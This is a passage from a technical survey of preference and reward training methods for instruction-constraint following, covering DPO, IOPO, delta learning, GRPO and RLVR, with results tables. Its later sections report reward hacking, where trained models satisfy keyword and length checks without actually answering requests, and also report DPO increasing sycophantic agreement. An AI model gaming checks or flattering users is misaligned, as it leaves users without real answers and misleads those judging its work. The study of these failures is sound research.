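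Huang and colleagues defend the method by arguing that learning a constraint is not fundamentally different from learning its opposite. The student is learning to do what the prompt requires, not to be vague or harsh in general. Most constraints also remain as written, since Llama already meets them. The gains on Multi-IF, which has no reversed constraints, show that the training carries over to normal requests.

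A constraint and its opposite are not always equally useful for training. "Use no commas" is demanding, but most texts meet its opposite, "use at least one comma", by accident, so a model learns little from it. Some rules should also not be reversed for training. Huang and colleagues give an example of a realistic constraint their method can generate, in which a medical chatbot must advise users with heart attack symptoms to seek professional help. The reversed prompt would forbid that advice, and the chosen answer would leave it out. Their tests of general ability covered chat, maths and programming, and would not detect damage from such pairs.

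Deleting the missed constraints would avoid these problems. Without E and F, the example prompt has four constraints. The chosen notice meets all four and the rejected notice meets only D, so the pair is dominating and its gap is three. Huang and colleagues used deletion only with KTO, the single-answer method. With KTO and deletion, Llama-3.1 8B scored 68.2% on SysBench, between 66.7% with DPO and 71.3% with RPO, but KTO's different loss makes this a poor test of deletion. According to Yamashita and colleagues, a reinforcement learning method called HiR also rewrites prompts to keep only the constraints that an answer met.

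RPO could also reverse fewer constraints. It reverses every constraint the chosen answer missed, including those the rejected answer also missed. Leaving the constraints that both answers missed unchanged would create no conflict, because the two answers tie on them whether or not they are reversed.

### One answer under two prompts

Reversal changes the prompt so that a given answer becomes right or wrong. An earlier method compared the two versions of the prompt directly. *Suri* (Pham, Sun and Iyyer, 2024) collected 20,000 human-written texts of 2,000 to 5,000 words, half of them for training. For each text, GPT-4-turbo wrote a prompt with about ten constraints that the text met, then altered the constraints slightly so that it no longer met them. This approach needs only one text per prompt, which is useful because long texts are difficult to judge against each other.

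Their loss combines SFT with a term that makes the text more likely under the correct prompt than under the altered one:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y\mid x_{\text{correct}})}{\text{odds}(y\mid x_{\text{altered}})}\right),\qquad \text{odds}=\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Each prompt in this training included only one constraint, to reduce noise. The pairs therefore had no conflicts, but the student never saw several constraints at once.

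The student, Mistral-7B-Instruct, became very good at recognising the right prompt for a text. With one constraint per prompt, it gave the text a higher probability under the correct version in 98.4% of cases, compared with 81.2% after SFT alone and 62.5% before training. But this evidently did little to help it meet constraints in its own writing. When people checked 30 new texts with 321 constraints, the student had fully met 68%, compared with 67% after SFT. The annotators did prefer its texts to those of the SFT model on coherence, informativeness and readability, by about two to one or more.

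*Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) also went beyond a single prompt by asking people which of two answers, each to a different prompt, suited its own prompt better.

### IOPO: two prompts and two answers

In *IOPO* (input-output preference optimisation), Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) compare two prompts and two answers at once. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who built CFBench.) Suppose prompt 1 asks for at most 80 words and prompt 2 for at least 100, and answer 1 has 70 words and answer 2 has 120. Each answer fits only the prompt with the same number. IOPO trains the student to prefer the two matching combinations, as a group, over the two mismatched ones.

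Let Δ<sub>12</sub> be the log-probability of answer 2 under prompt 1 in the student, minus the same quantity in the reference model, and define the other three combinations in the same way. Zhang and colleagues apply the Bradley–Terry model to the two groups and arrive at a loss of −log σ((Π<sub>1</sub> + Π<sub>2</sub>)/2), where

$$\Pi_1=\beta(2\Delta_{11}-\Delta_{12}-\Delta_{21}),\qquad \Pi_2=\beta(2\Delta_{22}-\Delta_{21}-\Delta_{12})$$

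Adding these and dividing by two gives

$$\frac{\Pi_1+\Pi_2}{2}=\underbrace{\beta(\Delta_{11}-\Delta_{12})}_{m_1}+\underbrace{\beta(\Delta_{22}-\Delta_{21})}_{m_2}$$

The first part is the ordinary DPO margin under prompt 1, with answer 1 chosen, and the second is the margin under prompt 2, with answer 2 chosen. IOPO is therefore DPO with two margins inside one sigmoid. Regrouping the same four terms as β(Δ<sub>11</sub> − Δ<sub>21</sub>) + β(Δ<sub>22</sub> − Δ<sub>12</sub>) compares each answer under the two prompts, as in *Suri*. Zhang and colleagues describe these as separate preferences over outputs and inputs, but in the combined loss they are two ways of writing the same sum. The normalising terms β log *Z*(*x*) cancel because each prompt appears once in each group.

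The shared sigmoid changes the gradient weight. Two separate DPO losses have the weights σ(−*m*<sub>1</sub>) and σ(−*m*<sub>2</sub>), while IOPO gives both margins the weight σ(−(*m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>)). Suppose the student has learned a little about the word limits, which adds 1 to each margin. Suppose it is also biased toward answer 1 under any prompt, perhaps because of the greeting, which adds 2 to the first margin and subtracts 2 from the second.

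| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Weight with separate losses | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Weight with IOPO | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In IOPO, any preference for answer 1 that holds under both prompts cancels out of the sum, so the loss depends only on how the preference changes with the prompt. This helps when the shared preference comes from accidental features of the answer, but it also means the student can reach a low loss while still ranking the answers wrongly under one prompt. Separate losses would put most of their weight on correcting that error. IOPO's weight also shrinks sooner as the margins grow. When both margins are 1.85, it is 0.02, compared with 0.14 for separate losses.

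### How IOPO's data was made

The training data comes from TRACE, which Zhang and colleagues built for this purpose. Qwen2-72B-Instruct added constraints of 26 kinds to simple prompts from public sources and filtered out redundant or incomplete prompts. It then answered the rest and rated its own answers, and only those with full marks remained. TRACE has 119,345 training prompts with 1 to 15 constraints each (4.36 on average) and 1,042 test prompts, which professional annotators checked.

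For IOPO, the same model was then told to add, delete or revise constraints so that the existing answer would fail the new prompt. It wrote an answer to the new prompt and kept that answer only if it earned full marks. Requiring two perfect answers avoids the conflict between constraints, but Huang and colleagues criticise this requirement as difficult to meet. Li and colleagues add that a model judging a whole answer often misses individual constraints.

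Adding or deleting a constraint also creates a logical problem. If prompt 2 is the water prompt with a phone number added, a perfect answer to prompt 2 is also a perfect answer to prompt 1, so the crossed combination of prompt 1 and answer 2 is not a mismatch. If prompt 2 instead deletes a constraint, an answer that meets the full list also meets the shorter one, so prompt 2 and answer 1 are not a mismatch. Of the three operations, only revising a constraint, as in the word-limit example, can make both crossed combinations wrong. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2-72B check the finished groups, which may have removed some of these cases.

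### What the joint loss adds

The paper's main comparison is less direct than it seems, because IOPO and the DPO baseline used different rejected answers. For DPO, Qwen2-72B generated an intentionally worse answer to each prompt. Jiang and colleagues had already found that making good answers worse gives weaker pairs than correcting bad ones.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran DPO on the IOPO data, splitting each group into two ordinary pairs so that both methods processed the same number of tokens. The ablation they describe as IOPO without input preference has the same loss and data as this control, and its scores fit their description of the control's results. The table lists it as "DPO on IOPO's data". The other ablation only compares the same answer under two prompts. All figures are whole-prompt accuracy, with strict scoring for IFEval. The TRACE column covers prompts with several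 constraints.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: IFEval | CFBench | TRACE | Qwen2-7B: IFEval | CFBench | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 35.7% | 52.9% | 51.6% | 39.1% | 54.5% |
| SFT | 71.0% | 43.2% | 62.9% | 52.3% | 40.4% | 56.1% |
| DPO | 71.5% | 48.1% | 69.2% | 52.7% | 45.1% | 67.2% |
| DPO on IOPO's data | 77.9% | 48.3% | 69.0% | 56.7% | 46.8% | 67.1% |
| Same answer, two prompts | 77.3% | 48.6% | 69.6% | 55.1% | 46.6% | 66.7% |
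| IOPO | 78.2% | 49.9% | 70.7% | 59.9% | 47.0% | 68.9% |

On IFEval, ordinary DPO made Llama worse and IOPO made it better, a difference of 6.7 points. DPO on IOPO's data, which pairs each answer with a prompt that it fits and one that it is supposed to fail, closed 6.4 points of that gap. The joint loss added only 0.3 points, or about two of the 541 prompts. For Qwen, the data accounts for 4.0 of the 7.2 points and the joint loss for 3.2. The joint loss improved every score, adding between 0.2 and 1.8 points on CFBench and TRACE, but most of the improvement on IFEval came from the data.

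Comparing the same answer under two prompts worked nearly as well as comparing two answers, whereas in *Suri* it barely improved constraint following over SFT. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but Zhang and colleagues trained on prompts with several constraints and on answers short enough for each constraint to affect a sizeable part of the text. This ablation worked even though it is flawed in theory, because the two β log *Z*(*x*) terms belong to different prompts and no longer cancel.

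IOPO needs about four times as much GPU memory as SFT and twice as much as DPO because it processes four combinations of prompt and answer together. Training took 34.3 hours, compared with 26.3 for DPO and 14.5 for SFT. A version that uses only Π<sub>1</sub> needs three combinations and about 1.5 times DPO's memory. It scored 2.0 points higher than DPO on average and 0.5 points lower than the full method. Splitting the groups into ordinary pairs needs no extra memory and lowered Llama's IFEval score by only 0.3 points.

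## What the stronger model contributes

A stronger model can help make preference pairs by writing or altering prompts, writing or judging answers, correcting failed answers, or writing programs that check answers. Most methods use it for more than one of these jobs, which makes it hard to tell which ones matter.

| Method | Prompts | Answers | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected answers | existing prompts with added constraints | student, then corrected by the teacher | handwritten programs |
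| Checklist feedback | real users' prompts | student | teacher judges and writes programs |
| Altered constraints | altered by the teacher | teacher | programs written by the teacher |
| Altered constraints, online version | altered by the teacher | student | programs written by the teacher |
| MuSC | altered by the student | student | none |

### When the student writes its own answers

The third and fourth rows come from the same paper and differ mainly in where the answers come from. In the online version, Li and colleagues sampled new answers from the student in every round of training. They describe this as training without supervision from advanced models, but DeepSeek v3.1 still altered the prompts and wrote the checking programs. The table shows whole-prompt and per-constraint accuracy averaged together over their four tests, when the prompts with altered constraints came from IFEval.

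| Pairs | Who wrote the answers | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 52.8% | 55.3% |
| Altered constraints | DeepSeek | 62.4% | 64.6% |
| Altered constraints | student | 57.5% | 59.3% |
| Rejection sampling | DeepSeek (chosen), student (rejected) | 53.4% | 56.6% |
| UltraIF | student | 49.5% | 57.3% |
| SPaR | student | 49.9% | 55.7% |

When both students wrote the answers themselves, they kept a little under half of the gain from training with altered constraints. That was more than they gained from rejection sampling, where DeepSeek wrote the chosen answers but the prompts were unchanged. In this comparison, the teacher's changes to the prompts helped more than its answers did.

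It is less clear which constraints need the teacher's answers. Switching Qwen from the teacher's answers to its own lowered whole-prompt accuracy on IFEval from 90.7% to 76.9% but raised it slightly on IFBench. The same switch lowered Llama's accuracy by only 2.2 points on IFEval but by 8.8 on IFBench.

UltraIF and SPaR each lowered Qwen's average score and slightly raised Llama's. SPaR's low average for Qwen comes entirely from FollowBench, where whole-prompt accuracy fell from 50.9% to 29.6%. Qwen's IFBench score rose with SPaR from 26.5% to 33.7%, the best result of any online run with Qwen. SPaR reported a gain on FollowBench with Llama-3-8B, so the loss in the rerun may be due more to its settings than to the lack of a teacher.

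### A better judge for the same answers

In the MuSC experiments, using GPT-4 to judge Llama-3-8B's sampled answers gave no better results on CFBench than having Llama judge them itself. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the answers being too similar.

A judge can only rank the answers it gets. If the student meets a constraint with probability *q* on a given prompt, two independent answers differ on that constraint with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). This is 50% at *q* = 0.5, but only 9.5% at *q* = 0.95 or *q* = 0.05. The student's average accuracy doesn't show how often its answers to the same prompt differ. A student that always keeps to the word limit on half of the prompts and never does on the other half averages 50%, but its answers to any one prompt never differ on the limit. Even a perfect judge then has to choose on other grounds, so the student learns nothing about word limits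 from the pair.

The training curves fit this explanation. Training on pairs that the student judged itself gave a higher loss and smaller margins than training on MuSC's pairs. Both measures changed sharply only in the second pass over the data, which suggests that the student was memorising individual pairs.

On other tests, however, the student did better with GPT-4 as judge than when it judged itself, by 1.0 or 3.1 points on FollowBench, depending on the source of the prompts, and by about 1.5 points on ComplexBench. The student then judged itself with branch-solve-merge, a method that splits an evaluation into separate criteria and combines the results. This raised its score on CFBench to 28% to 29%, 3 points more than with GPT-4 as judge, and it did about as well or better on FollowBench and ComplexBench.

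The choice of judge also made little difference in *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models built on Llama 3.1. Five judges labelled the same 10,000 prompts and their answers. The resulting models scored between 58.2% and 60.4% on IFEval, with GPT-4o as the best judge and Llama 3.1 70B as the worst. The answers came from many different models, so the differences between them were probably large enough for any of the judges to detect.

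Correcting answers seems to require more ability than ranking them. Training Llama-3-8B on its own corrections lowered its accuracy on CFBench and reduced its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.1% to 8.0%.

### Pairs from models weaker than the student

The teacher may not need to be stronger than the student. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a student can learn from two weak answers if one is better than the other in a useful way. Even if the chosen answer is no better than what the student already writes, so that SFT on it would not help, DPO can still improve the student because it trains on the difference, or delta, between the answers.

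The simplest test counted the bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen answer and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at about 6.

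This supports the hypothesis, but it also shows a risk in training models to follow constraints. The student learned to write more headings but couldn't learn from the pairs when to stop. A model that learned to add bullet points in the same way would fail a prompt that asks for exactly three. Pairs like those in the word-limit experiments, where the same answer wins under one prompt and loses under another, guard against this.

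In a more realistic test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. This raised its IFEval score from 78.2% to 80.0%, while SFT on its own answers lowered it to 76.3%. Training on the reversed pairs gave 78.6%, so the direction of the preference accounted for about 1.4 points.

Geng and colleagues then took Tülu 3's 8B model after SFT and replaced the preference data Tülu 3 had used. They kept the prompts but had a small model write every chosen answer and an even smaller one write every rejected answer. No judge evaluated the pairs. The last column shows the average over 11 benchmarks.

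| Models that wrote the pairs | Their own IFEval scores | Student's IFEval score | Student's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 71.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 44.2% and 28.8% | 72.5% | 59.3% |
| Llama-3.2 3B over 1B | 76.5% and 54.5% | 75.0% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 64.0% and 44.2% | 78.6% | 63.4% |
| Tülu 3's original data | | 80.4% | 63.0% |

Training on pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B raised the student's IFEval score by 7.3 points, even though both models were worse at the test than the student. Training on the original data, for which GPT-4o's ratings alone cost about $10,000, gave a score 1.8 points higher on IFEval but slightly lower on average. The gap between the two models does not fully predict the gain. The Llama pair had a slightly larger gap on IFEval and a better model writing the chosen answers, but it helped only half as much.

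When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs of answers from Qwen 3B and 1.5B, it preferred the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave 79.5% on IFEval, less than a point higher than training with the larger model's answer always preferred. The experiment therefore removes the strong model from writing and judging answers, but still relies on it for the prompts, which came from Tülu 3 and included tens of thousands with added constraints.

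Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models. Performance rose with the average quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's scale from 1 to 5, and then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers stopped helping much once they were about as good as the student's own. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the student worse. Both answers in these pairs were much better than the student's own, and both became less likely during training, so DPO was probably suppressing good answers along with the rejected ones.

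### Why two poor teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a far simpler model than a language model. Each input *x* is a list of *d* random numbers, and the correct label is 1 if the dot product of *x* with a hidden vector θ<sup>*</sup> is positive and 0 otherwise. A model is a vector too, and its accuracy depends only on α, the cosine of the angle between it and θ<sup>*</sup>. Two teachers, the better θ<sub>c</sub> and the worse θ<sub>r</sub>, label every input. Training makes the better teacher's label *y<sub>c</sub>* more likely and the worse teacher's label *y<sub>r</sub>* less likely.

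The student's own prediction cancels out of the gradient, and the average step is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_c-y_r)\,x\big]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}\right)$$

The part of this step that points towards θ<sup>*</sup> is proportional to α<sub>c</sub> − α<sub>r</sub>. It is positive whenever the first teacher is better, however bad both are. The rest of the step comes from the teachers' errors. A student with cosine α<sub>0</sub> improves at first if

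$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,e_\Delta\rangle>0$$

where *e*<sub>0</sub> is the student's error, meaning the part of its direction perpendicular to θ<sup>*</sup>, and *e*<sub>Δ</sub> is the same part of the difference between the teachers. With many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular to each other, so the second term is usually close to 0.

Suppose the student has a cosine of 0.8 and the teachers 0.5 and 0.3, which correspond to accuracies of about 80%, 67% and 60%. If all their errors are perpendicular, the student's accuracy first rises during training, then falls towards 55% because the accumulated steps eventually outweigh what it started with. The theorem guarantees an improvement, but even at the best stopping point accuracy has risen only from 79.5% to 79.6%.

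The gain can be much larger if the teachers make the same mistakes, because these cancel in the difference. This is also why it helps to keep incidental differences small in ordinary pairs. It may partly explain why two models from one family make good teachers, since they probably share many tendencies.

### The case for the student's own answers

Answers sampled from the student are called on-policy. The argument for using them as rejected answers is that they contain mistakes the student makes, and lowering the probability of a mistake it would never make changes little.

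In *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), a study of language models as counsellors, a student trained with scripted rejected answers learned to tell good replies from bad ones in nearly 80% of the training pairs, but the replies it wrote did not change. DPO had only lowered the probability of answers that the student was already unlikely to give. Its behaviour changed once the pairs included its own failures. The task did not involve lists of constraints, but the same could happen with a rejected notice whose faults are cruder than those the student would make.

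A similar argument applies to chosen answers. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, not the Li and colleagues who altered constraints) describes a small model from the Chinese video platform Bilibili. To teach it to refuse unsafe requests, its developers first used refusals written by people. The model assigned these texts very low probability, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose other skills. Training on refusals that the model wrote itself, after a system message instructing it to refuse, avoided both problems.

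Taking all the chosen answers or all the rejected ones from the student is risky. In the *AIR* experiments, He and colleagues compared datasets in which the student wrote half of the answers. Results were best when the student's answers appeared on both sides, and much worse when it had written all the chosen answers or all the rejected ones. He and colleagues suspect that in those cases the student learns to recognise who wrote an answer instead of what makes it better. Li and colleagues' version of rejection sampling has this flaw.

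On-policy answers are also not strictly necessary. Geng and colleagues' best pairs contained none, and the student improved anyway.

### Preference stages in published models

Developers who publish their training recipes usually apply DPO after SFT, with constraints as one topic among many. In Tülu 3's 8B model, about 35% of the 271,409 preference pairs were aimed at constraints. They came from three sources:

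- For almost 20,000 pairs, GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one constraint, so that an answer to the new prompt would break the original. That answer became the rejected one.
- For about 65,500 pairs, the developers added IFEval's types of constraint to existing prompts. Four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the best average became the chosen one.
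- Almost 11,000 pairs used real requests that already contained constraints.

The first source improved IFEval considerably. For the second, the developers made another 66,000 pairs and ran checking programs on the chosen answers, but only about 26,000 passed. The answer GPT-4o chose missed a constraint in about 60% of cases, perhaps because instruction following was only one of the four criteria it rated. Adding the 26,000 verified pairs raised IFEval by one point and slightly lowered the average over all benchmarks, so the final mixture used the unverified version.

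New prompts were more useful than more pairs for existing prompts. Making 383,000 pairs from 64,000 prompts worked no better on average than one pair per prompt. The developers divided each answer's change in log-probability by the answer's length in tokens before computing the margin, so a change of 0.1 per token counts equally in an 80-token notice and a 300-token one. In an early test, this version of DPO raised the average score from 55.7 to 57.3, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 55.2.

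*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later family of open models whose training relies heavily on delta learning. Its developers first tried to update the older recipe with a better judge and better models to write the answers, but this made the results worse. Nearly all the answers were good, so the pairs had little contrast. The recipe worked once they included answers from weak models for every prompt and used the worst answer as the rejected one.

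According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the Olmo 3 preference data consists of 125,000 pairs with Qwen3-32B chosen over Qwen3-0.6B, 125,000 judged by GPT, and 10,000 from longer conversations. This mixture is for the Instruct models, which answer directly. The data for the Think models, which reason at length first, contains only pairs from the two Qwen models. The table shows how DPO changed the scores on the two constraint tests.

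| Model | IFEval: after SFT | after DPO | IFBench: after SFT | after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 77.9% | 75.9% | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| Think 32B | 83.7% | 82.3% | 37.0% | 34.4% |
| Instruct 7B | 81.7% | 82.0% | 27.4% | 29.3% |
| Instruct 32B | 87.7% | 87.3% | 29.7% | 36.3% |

Both Think models became worse at following constraints, although DPO improved their average over a broad set of tests. Qwen3-32B scores 25 points higher on IFEval than Qwen3-0.6B, so the pairs had a large gap in this skill too. Constraint following may have declined because most of the text in these pairs is reasoning, while the constraints apply only to the final answer. Preference pairs from two models that differ in general quality can evidently improve mathematics and programming without improving constraint following.

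The general difference can also carry unwanted habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* found that DPO more than doubled how often the 7B model sycophantically agreed with users. Training only on the pairs from the two Qwen models increased this behavior more than training only on the GPT-judged pairs.

Later reports still use DPO, with pairs from different sources. For *Jais 2* (2026), an Arabic-centred family of models, a leading commercial-grade model criticised existing answers and wrote the preferred ones. This produced over 200,000 pairs, some of them for instruction following. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) lists almost 8,000 synthetic Japanese instruction-following pairs for each of its two models. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reuses Olmo 3's pairs for a model that sends each token through only some of its parts. DPO at first made that model worse than SFT alone, and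 worked only after the developers switched off the mechanisms that balance the load between those parts.

The Bilibili model is the exception, because people built and labelled its constraint pairs by hand. On an internal test scored out of 3, DPO raised instruction following from 2.143 to 2.178. The full training set had over 100,000 pairs on writing, safety and constraints, so we can't infer much from this small gain about the value of handmade pairs. The developers single out length control as a success.

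## Pairs compared with rewards computed for each constraint

Many of the methods above check an answer against every constraint and then reduce the results to a better-or-worse label. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead turns the results into a reward, usually the share of constraints met. Training makes high-reward answers more likely, and the updated student writes new answers at each step.

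### One group of four notices

Most RLVR work on constraints uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. For a group of answers with rewards *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r<sub>G</sub>*, the advantage of answer *i* is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

where μ and σ are the group's mean reward and standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the student writes four notices for the water prompt.

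| | Notice 1 | Notice 2 | Notice 3 | Notice 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 80 words | met | missed | met | missed |
| Exactly three bullet points | met | met | met | missed |
| No "inconvenience" | met | met | missed | met |
| Friendly tone | met | met | met | met |
| Simple enough for a ten-year-old | met | met | met | missed |
| Reward | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Advantage | +1.15 | +0.23 | +0.23 | −1.61 |

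GRPO then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_i,1-c,1+c)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where ρ<sub>i</sub> is the answer's probability under the updated student divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. With *c* = 0.2, a good answer brings no further benefit once its probability has risen by 20%. The KL term penalises drift from the reference model, as in the goal behind DPO.

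A single preference pair would probably use notices 1 and 4 and discard the other two. Its label would be the same if notice 4 had missed one constraint instead of three. GRPO uses all four notices and the sizes of the differences between them.

But the reward does not show which constraints an answer missed. Notices 2 and 3 miss different constraints but get the same advantage, which applies to every token, as in DPO. This group also pushes the model slightly towards the forbidden word "inconvenience", because the one notice that contains it has an advantage of +0.23, while the advantages of the other three add up to −0.23. Pairing notices 1 and 4 would not have this effect, since neither contains the word. Such effects should average out over many groups unless constraints compete with each other, which is also a problem for pairs.

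Some developers give a reward of 1 to perfect answers and 0 to all others. This reward matches whole-prompt accuracy, but it gives notices 2, 3 and 4 the same advantage of −0.58.

### The same prompts, with pairs and with rewards

Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO and GRPO on the same 31,751 prompts with the same checking programs. To make the DPO pairs, they had five other models answer each prompt. The chosen answer met every constraint, and the rejected answer missed at least one. The researchers started from two versions of Tülu 3's 8B model, one after SFT and one after SFT and general DPO. The table shows strict accuracy.

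| Training | From the SFT model: IFEval | IFBench | From the DPO model: IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.9% | 25.2% | 79.7% | 29.3% |
| GRPO | 85.8% | 28.6% | 89.7% | 30.6% |

GRPO leads by 9 to 10 points on IFEval but by only 3.4 and 1.3 points on IFBench, whose constraint types the training did not cover. The IFBench leads amount to about ten and four of the 300 prompts.

GRPO and DPO used the same prompts, but GRPO trained on new answers from the student, while DPO trained on a fixed set of answers from other models. The DPO runs also used a β of 5. With the ordinary DPO loss, a pair's gradient weight would fall to 0.024 once the preferred answer had gained only 0.74 log units relative to the rejected one, so each pair would soon have almost no effect on training. A β of 5 is much less extreme if the loss divides each answer's log-probabilities by its length, as Tülu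 3's did. For a 100-token answer, it then corresponds to an ordinary β of about 0.05.

In the experiment with dominating pairs described earlier, Yamashita and colleagues also trained the same student with GRPO. Both methods used the student's fresh answers, so this difference was absent. The table shows whole-prompt accuracy by number of constraints.

| Training | 1 | 3 | 5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
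| GRPO, reward for perfect answers only | 90.7% | 45.8% | 19.8% | 56.4% |
| GRPO, reward for the share met | 90.1% | 48.7% | 20.5% | 57.1% |
| DPO on dominating pairs | 92.4% | 53.4% | 25.2% | 61.0% |

Here DPO scores about 4 points higher, which is more than the variation between runs. On a second set of multi-constraint prompts, DPO and GRPO with the share as reward scored about the same, at 89.0% and 89.1%. GRPO was slightly ahead in programming, where a 0.6-billion-parameter student solved 42.5% of short Python problems with GRPO and 39.7% with DPO. Neither loss is better in general, and much of GRPO's lead in Pyatkin's experiment may have come from its fresh answers.

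The artificial programming task with 60 checks shows how rewarding a program for the share of checks it passes can go wrong. In one version, the program had to treat multiples of 3, multiples of 11 and multiples of both differently. After GRPO had sampled 153,600 programs, the average program passed 98% of the checks, but the chance that a program correctly handled 33, the only number up to 60 divisible by both, was 0.03%. Passing 59 of 60 checks already earns nearly the full reward, so there was little pressure to fix the last one.

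### Constraints outside the training set

Pyatkin's full recipe did much better on unfamiliar constraints than the runs in the comparison with DPO. It adds 29 new constraint types to IFEval's 25 and samples 16 answers per prompt. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. The DPO version of Tülu 3 rose from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, and from 7.0% to 48.1% on constraints about individual words.

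The skill still depended partly on the numbers in the training prompts. For example, student models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than those trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested values worked as well as training on exactly those values, and often better.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student, the recipe raised IFBench accuracy from 31.3% to 45.9%. Li and colleagues' pairs with altered constraints raised the same model's accuracy from 26.5% to 34.9%. These results are only weak evidence about which method works better, because the two papers used very different amounts of data. Their scores for the untrained model also differ by almost 5 points, so their evaluations were not the same.

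### Meeting the checks without answering the request

A checking program does not test whether a response makes sense. One of Pyatkin's prompts asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and adds constraints on length, keywords and highlighting. The trained model repeated the required keywords in bold and gave no calculation. This is reward hacking, also called over-optimisation, in which training raises the reward while worsening what the reward is supposed to measure.

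The training also lowered scores for ordinary answers. The DPO version of Tülu 3 improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. Its knowledge and maths scores fell by only 1 to 2 points.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured the damage more directly in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. They used the data that Pyatkin's group released to train models in five setups: Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, each with and without reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well each response answered the request on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows averages across the five setups.

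| Training | IFBench accuracy | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| RLVR | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| RLVR with a correction for quality | 34.6% | 4.59 |

Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because a strict constraint can rule out the best answer. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had passed the checks before training. The smallest model's average answer shrank from 485 tokens to 152. On three benchmarks that also judge soft constraints and content, RLVR improved only 14 of 45 scores.

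Published models have the same problem. In all three pairs of Olmo 3 models that Yoon and colleagues compared, the version after RLVR met more constraints than the DPO version but gave worse answers. Among leading models, higher IFBench scores also tended to go with lower quality. When a prompt required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. IFBench rankings therefore partly reflect how much a model sacrifices answer quality to meet constraints.

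Pyatkin and colleagues also added a general reward model. An answer that meets at least one constraint gains 1 point if the reward model scores it above 7 and loses 0.5 otherwise. AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6%, but IFBench accuracy was only 30.0%, so most of the gain over the original 25.5% was lost. They describe instruction following as slightly lower, which understates the loss, though this run may also have been shorter than the main one.

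Yoon's correction needs no extra model. Before training, the student answers each request once with the constraints and once without. The frozen reference model then calculates how likely each answer's tokens are, on average, given the request alone. During training, an answer earns a bonus of 0.1 if its likelihood lies between these two values and it meets at least one constraint. If its likelihood is above the higher value, it gets no reward, because very predictable text tends to be repetitive. The correction kept quality at its original level but lost more than half of the gain in constraints met. A stronger KL penalty was a worse compromise. When the penalty was strong enough to restore the smallest model's quality, IFBench accuracy was 23.0%, up from 22.2% before training.

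*IFDECORATOR* (2025) instead adds a check that the answer serves the user's intent, and trip wires that detect attempts to exploit the verifier. Training on pairs can also teach a model such shortcuts, as it did with the DPO model that wrote "highlighted phrase" over and over.

### Programs and a judging model in one reward

The rewards described so far cover only hard constraints. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) adds soft ones. A program scores an answer 1 if it meets all the hard constraints and 0 otherwise, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scores the soft constraints the same way. The reward is the average of the two scores. In the water example, notice 1 gets 1, notices 2 and 3 get 0.5 because they fail only hard constraints, and notice 4 gets 0.

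Llama-3.1-70B generated constraints from existing answers that already met them, which avoids impossible combinations. The resulting 22,000 prompts have an average of 6.2 constraints, and about 78% of the constraints are soft. RLVR needs no example answers, so nobody had to write or filter any.

The table shows how Tülu 3's SFT model scored when Peng's group changed the verifier. The IFEval column gives strict whole-prompt accuracy. The paper labels its CFBench scores as whole-prompt accuracy too, but they look like per-constraint accuracy because they are close to the per-constraint scores *STAIF* reports for some of the same models.

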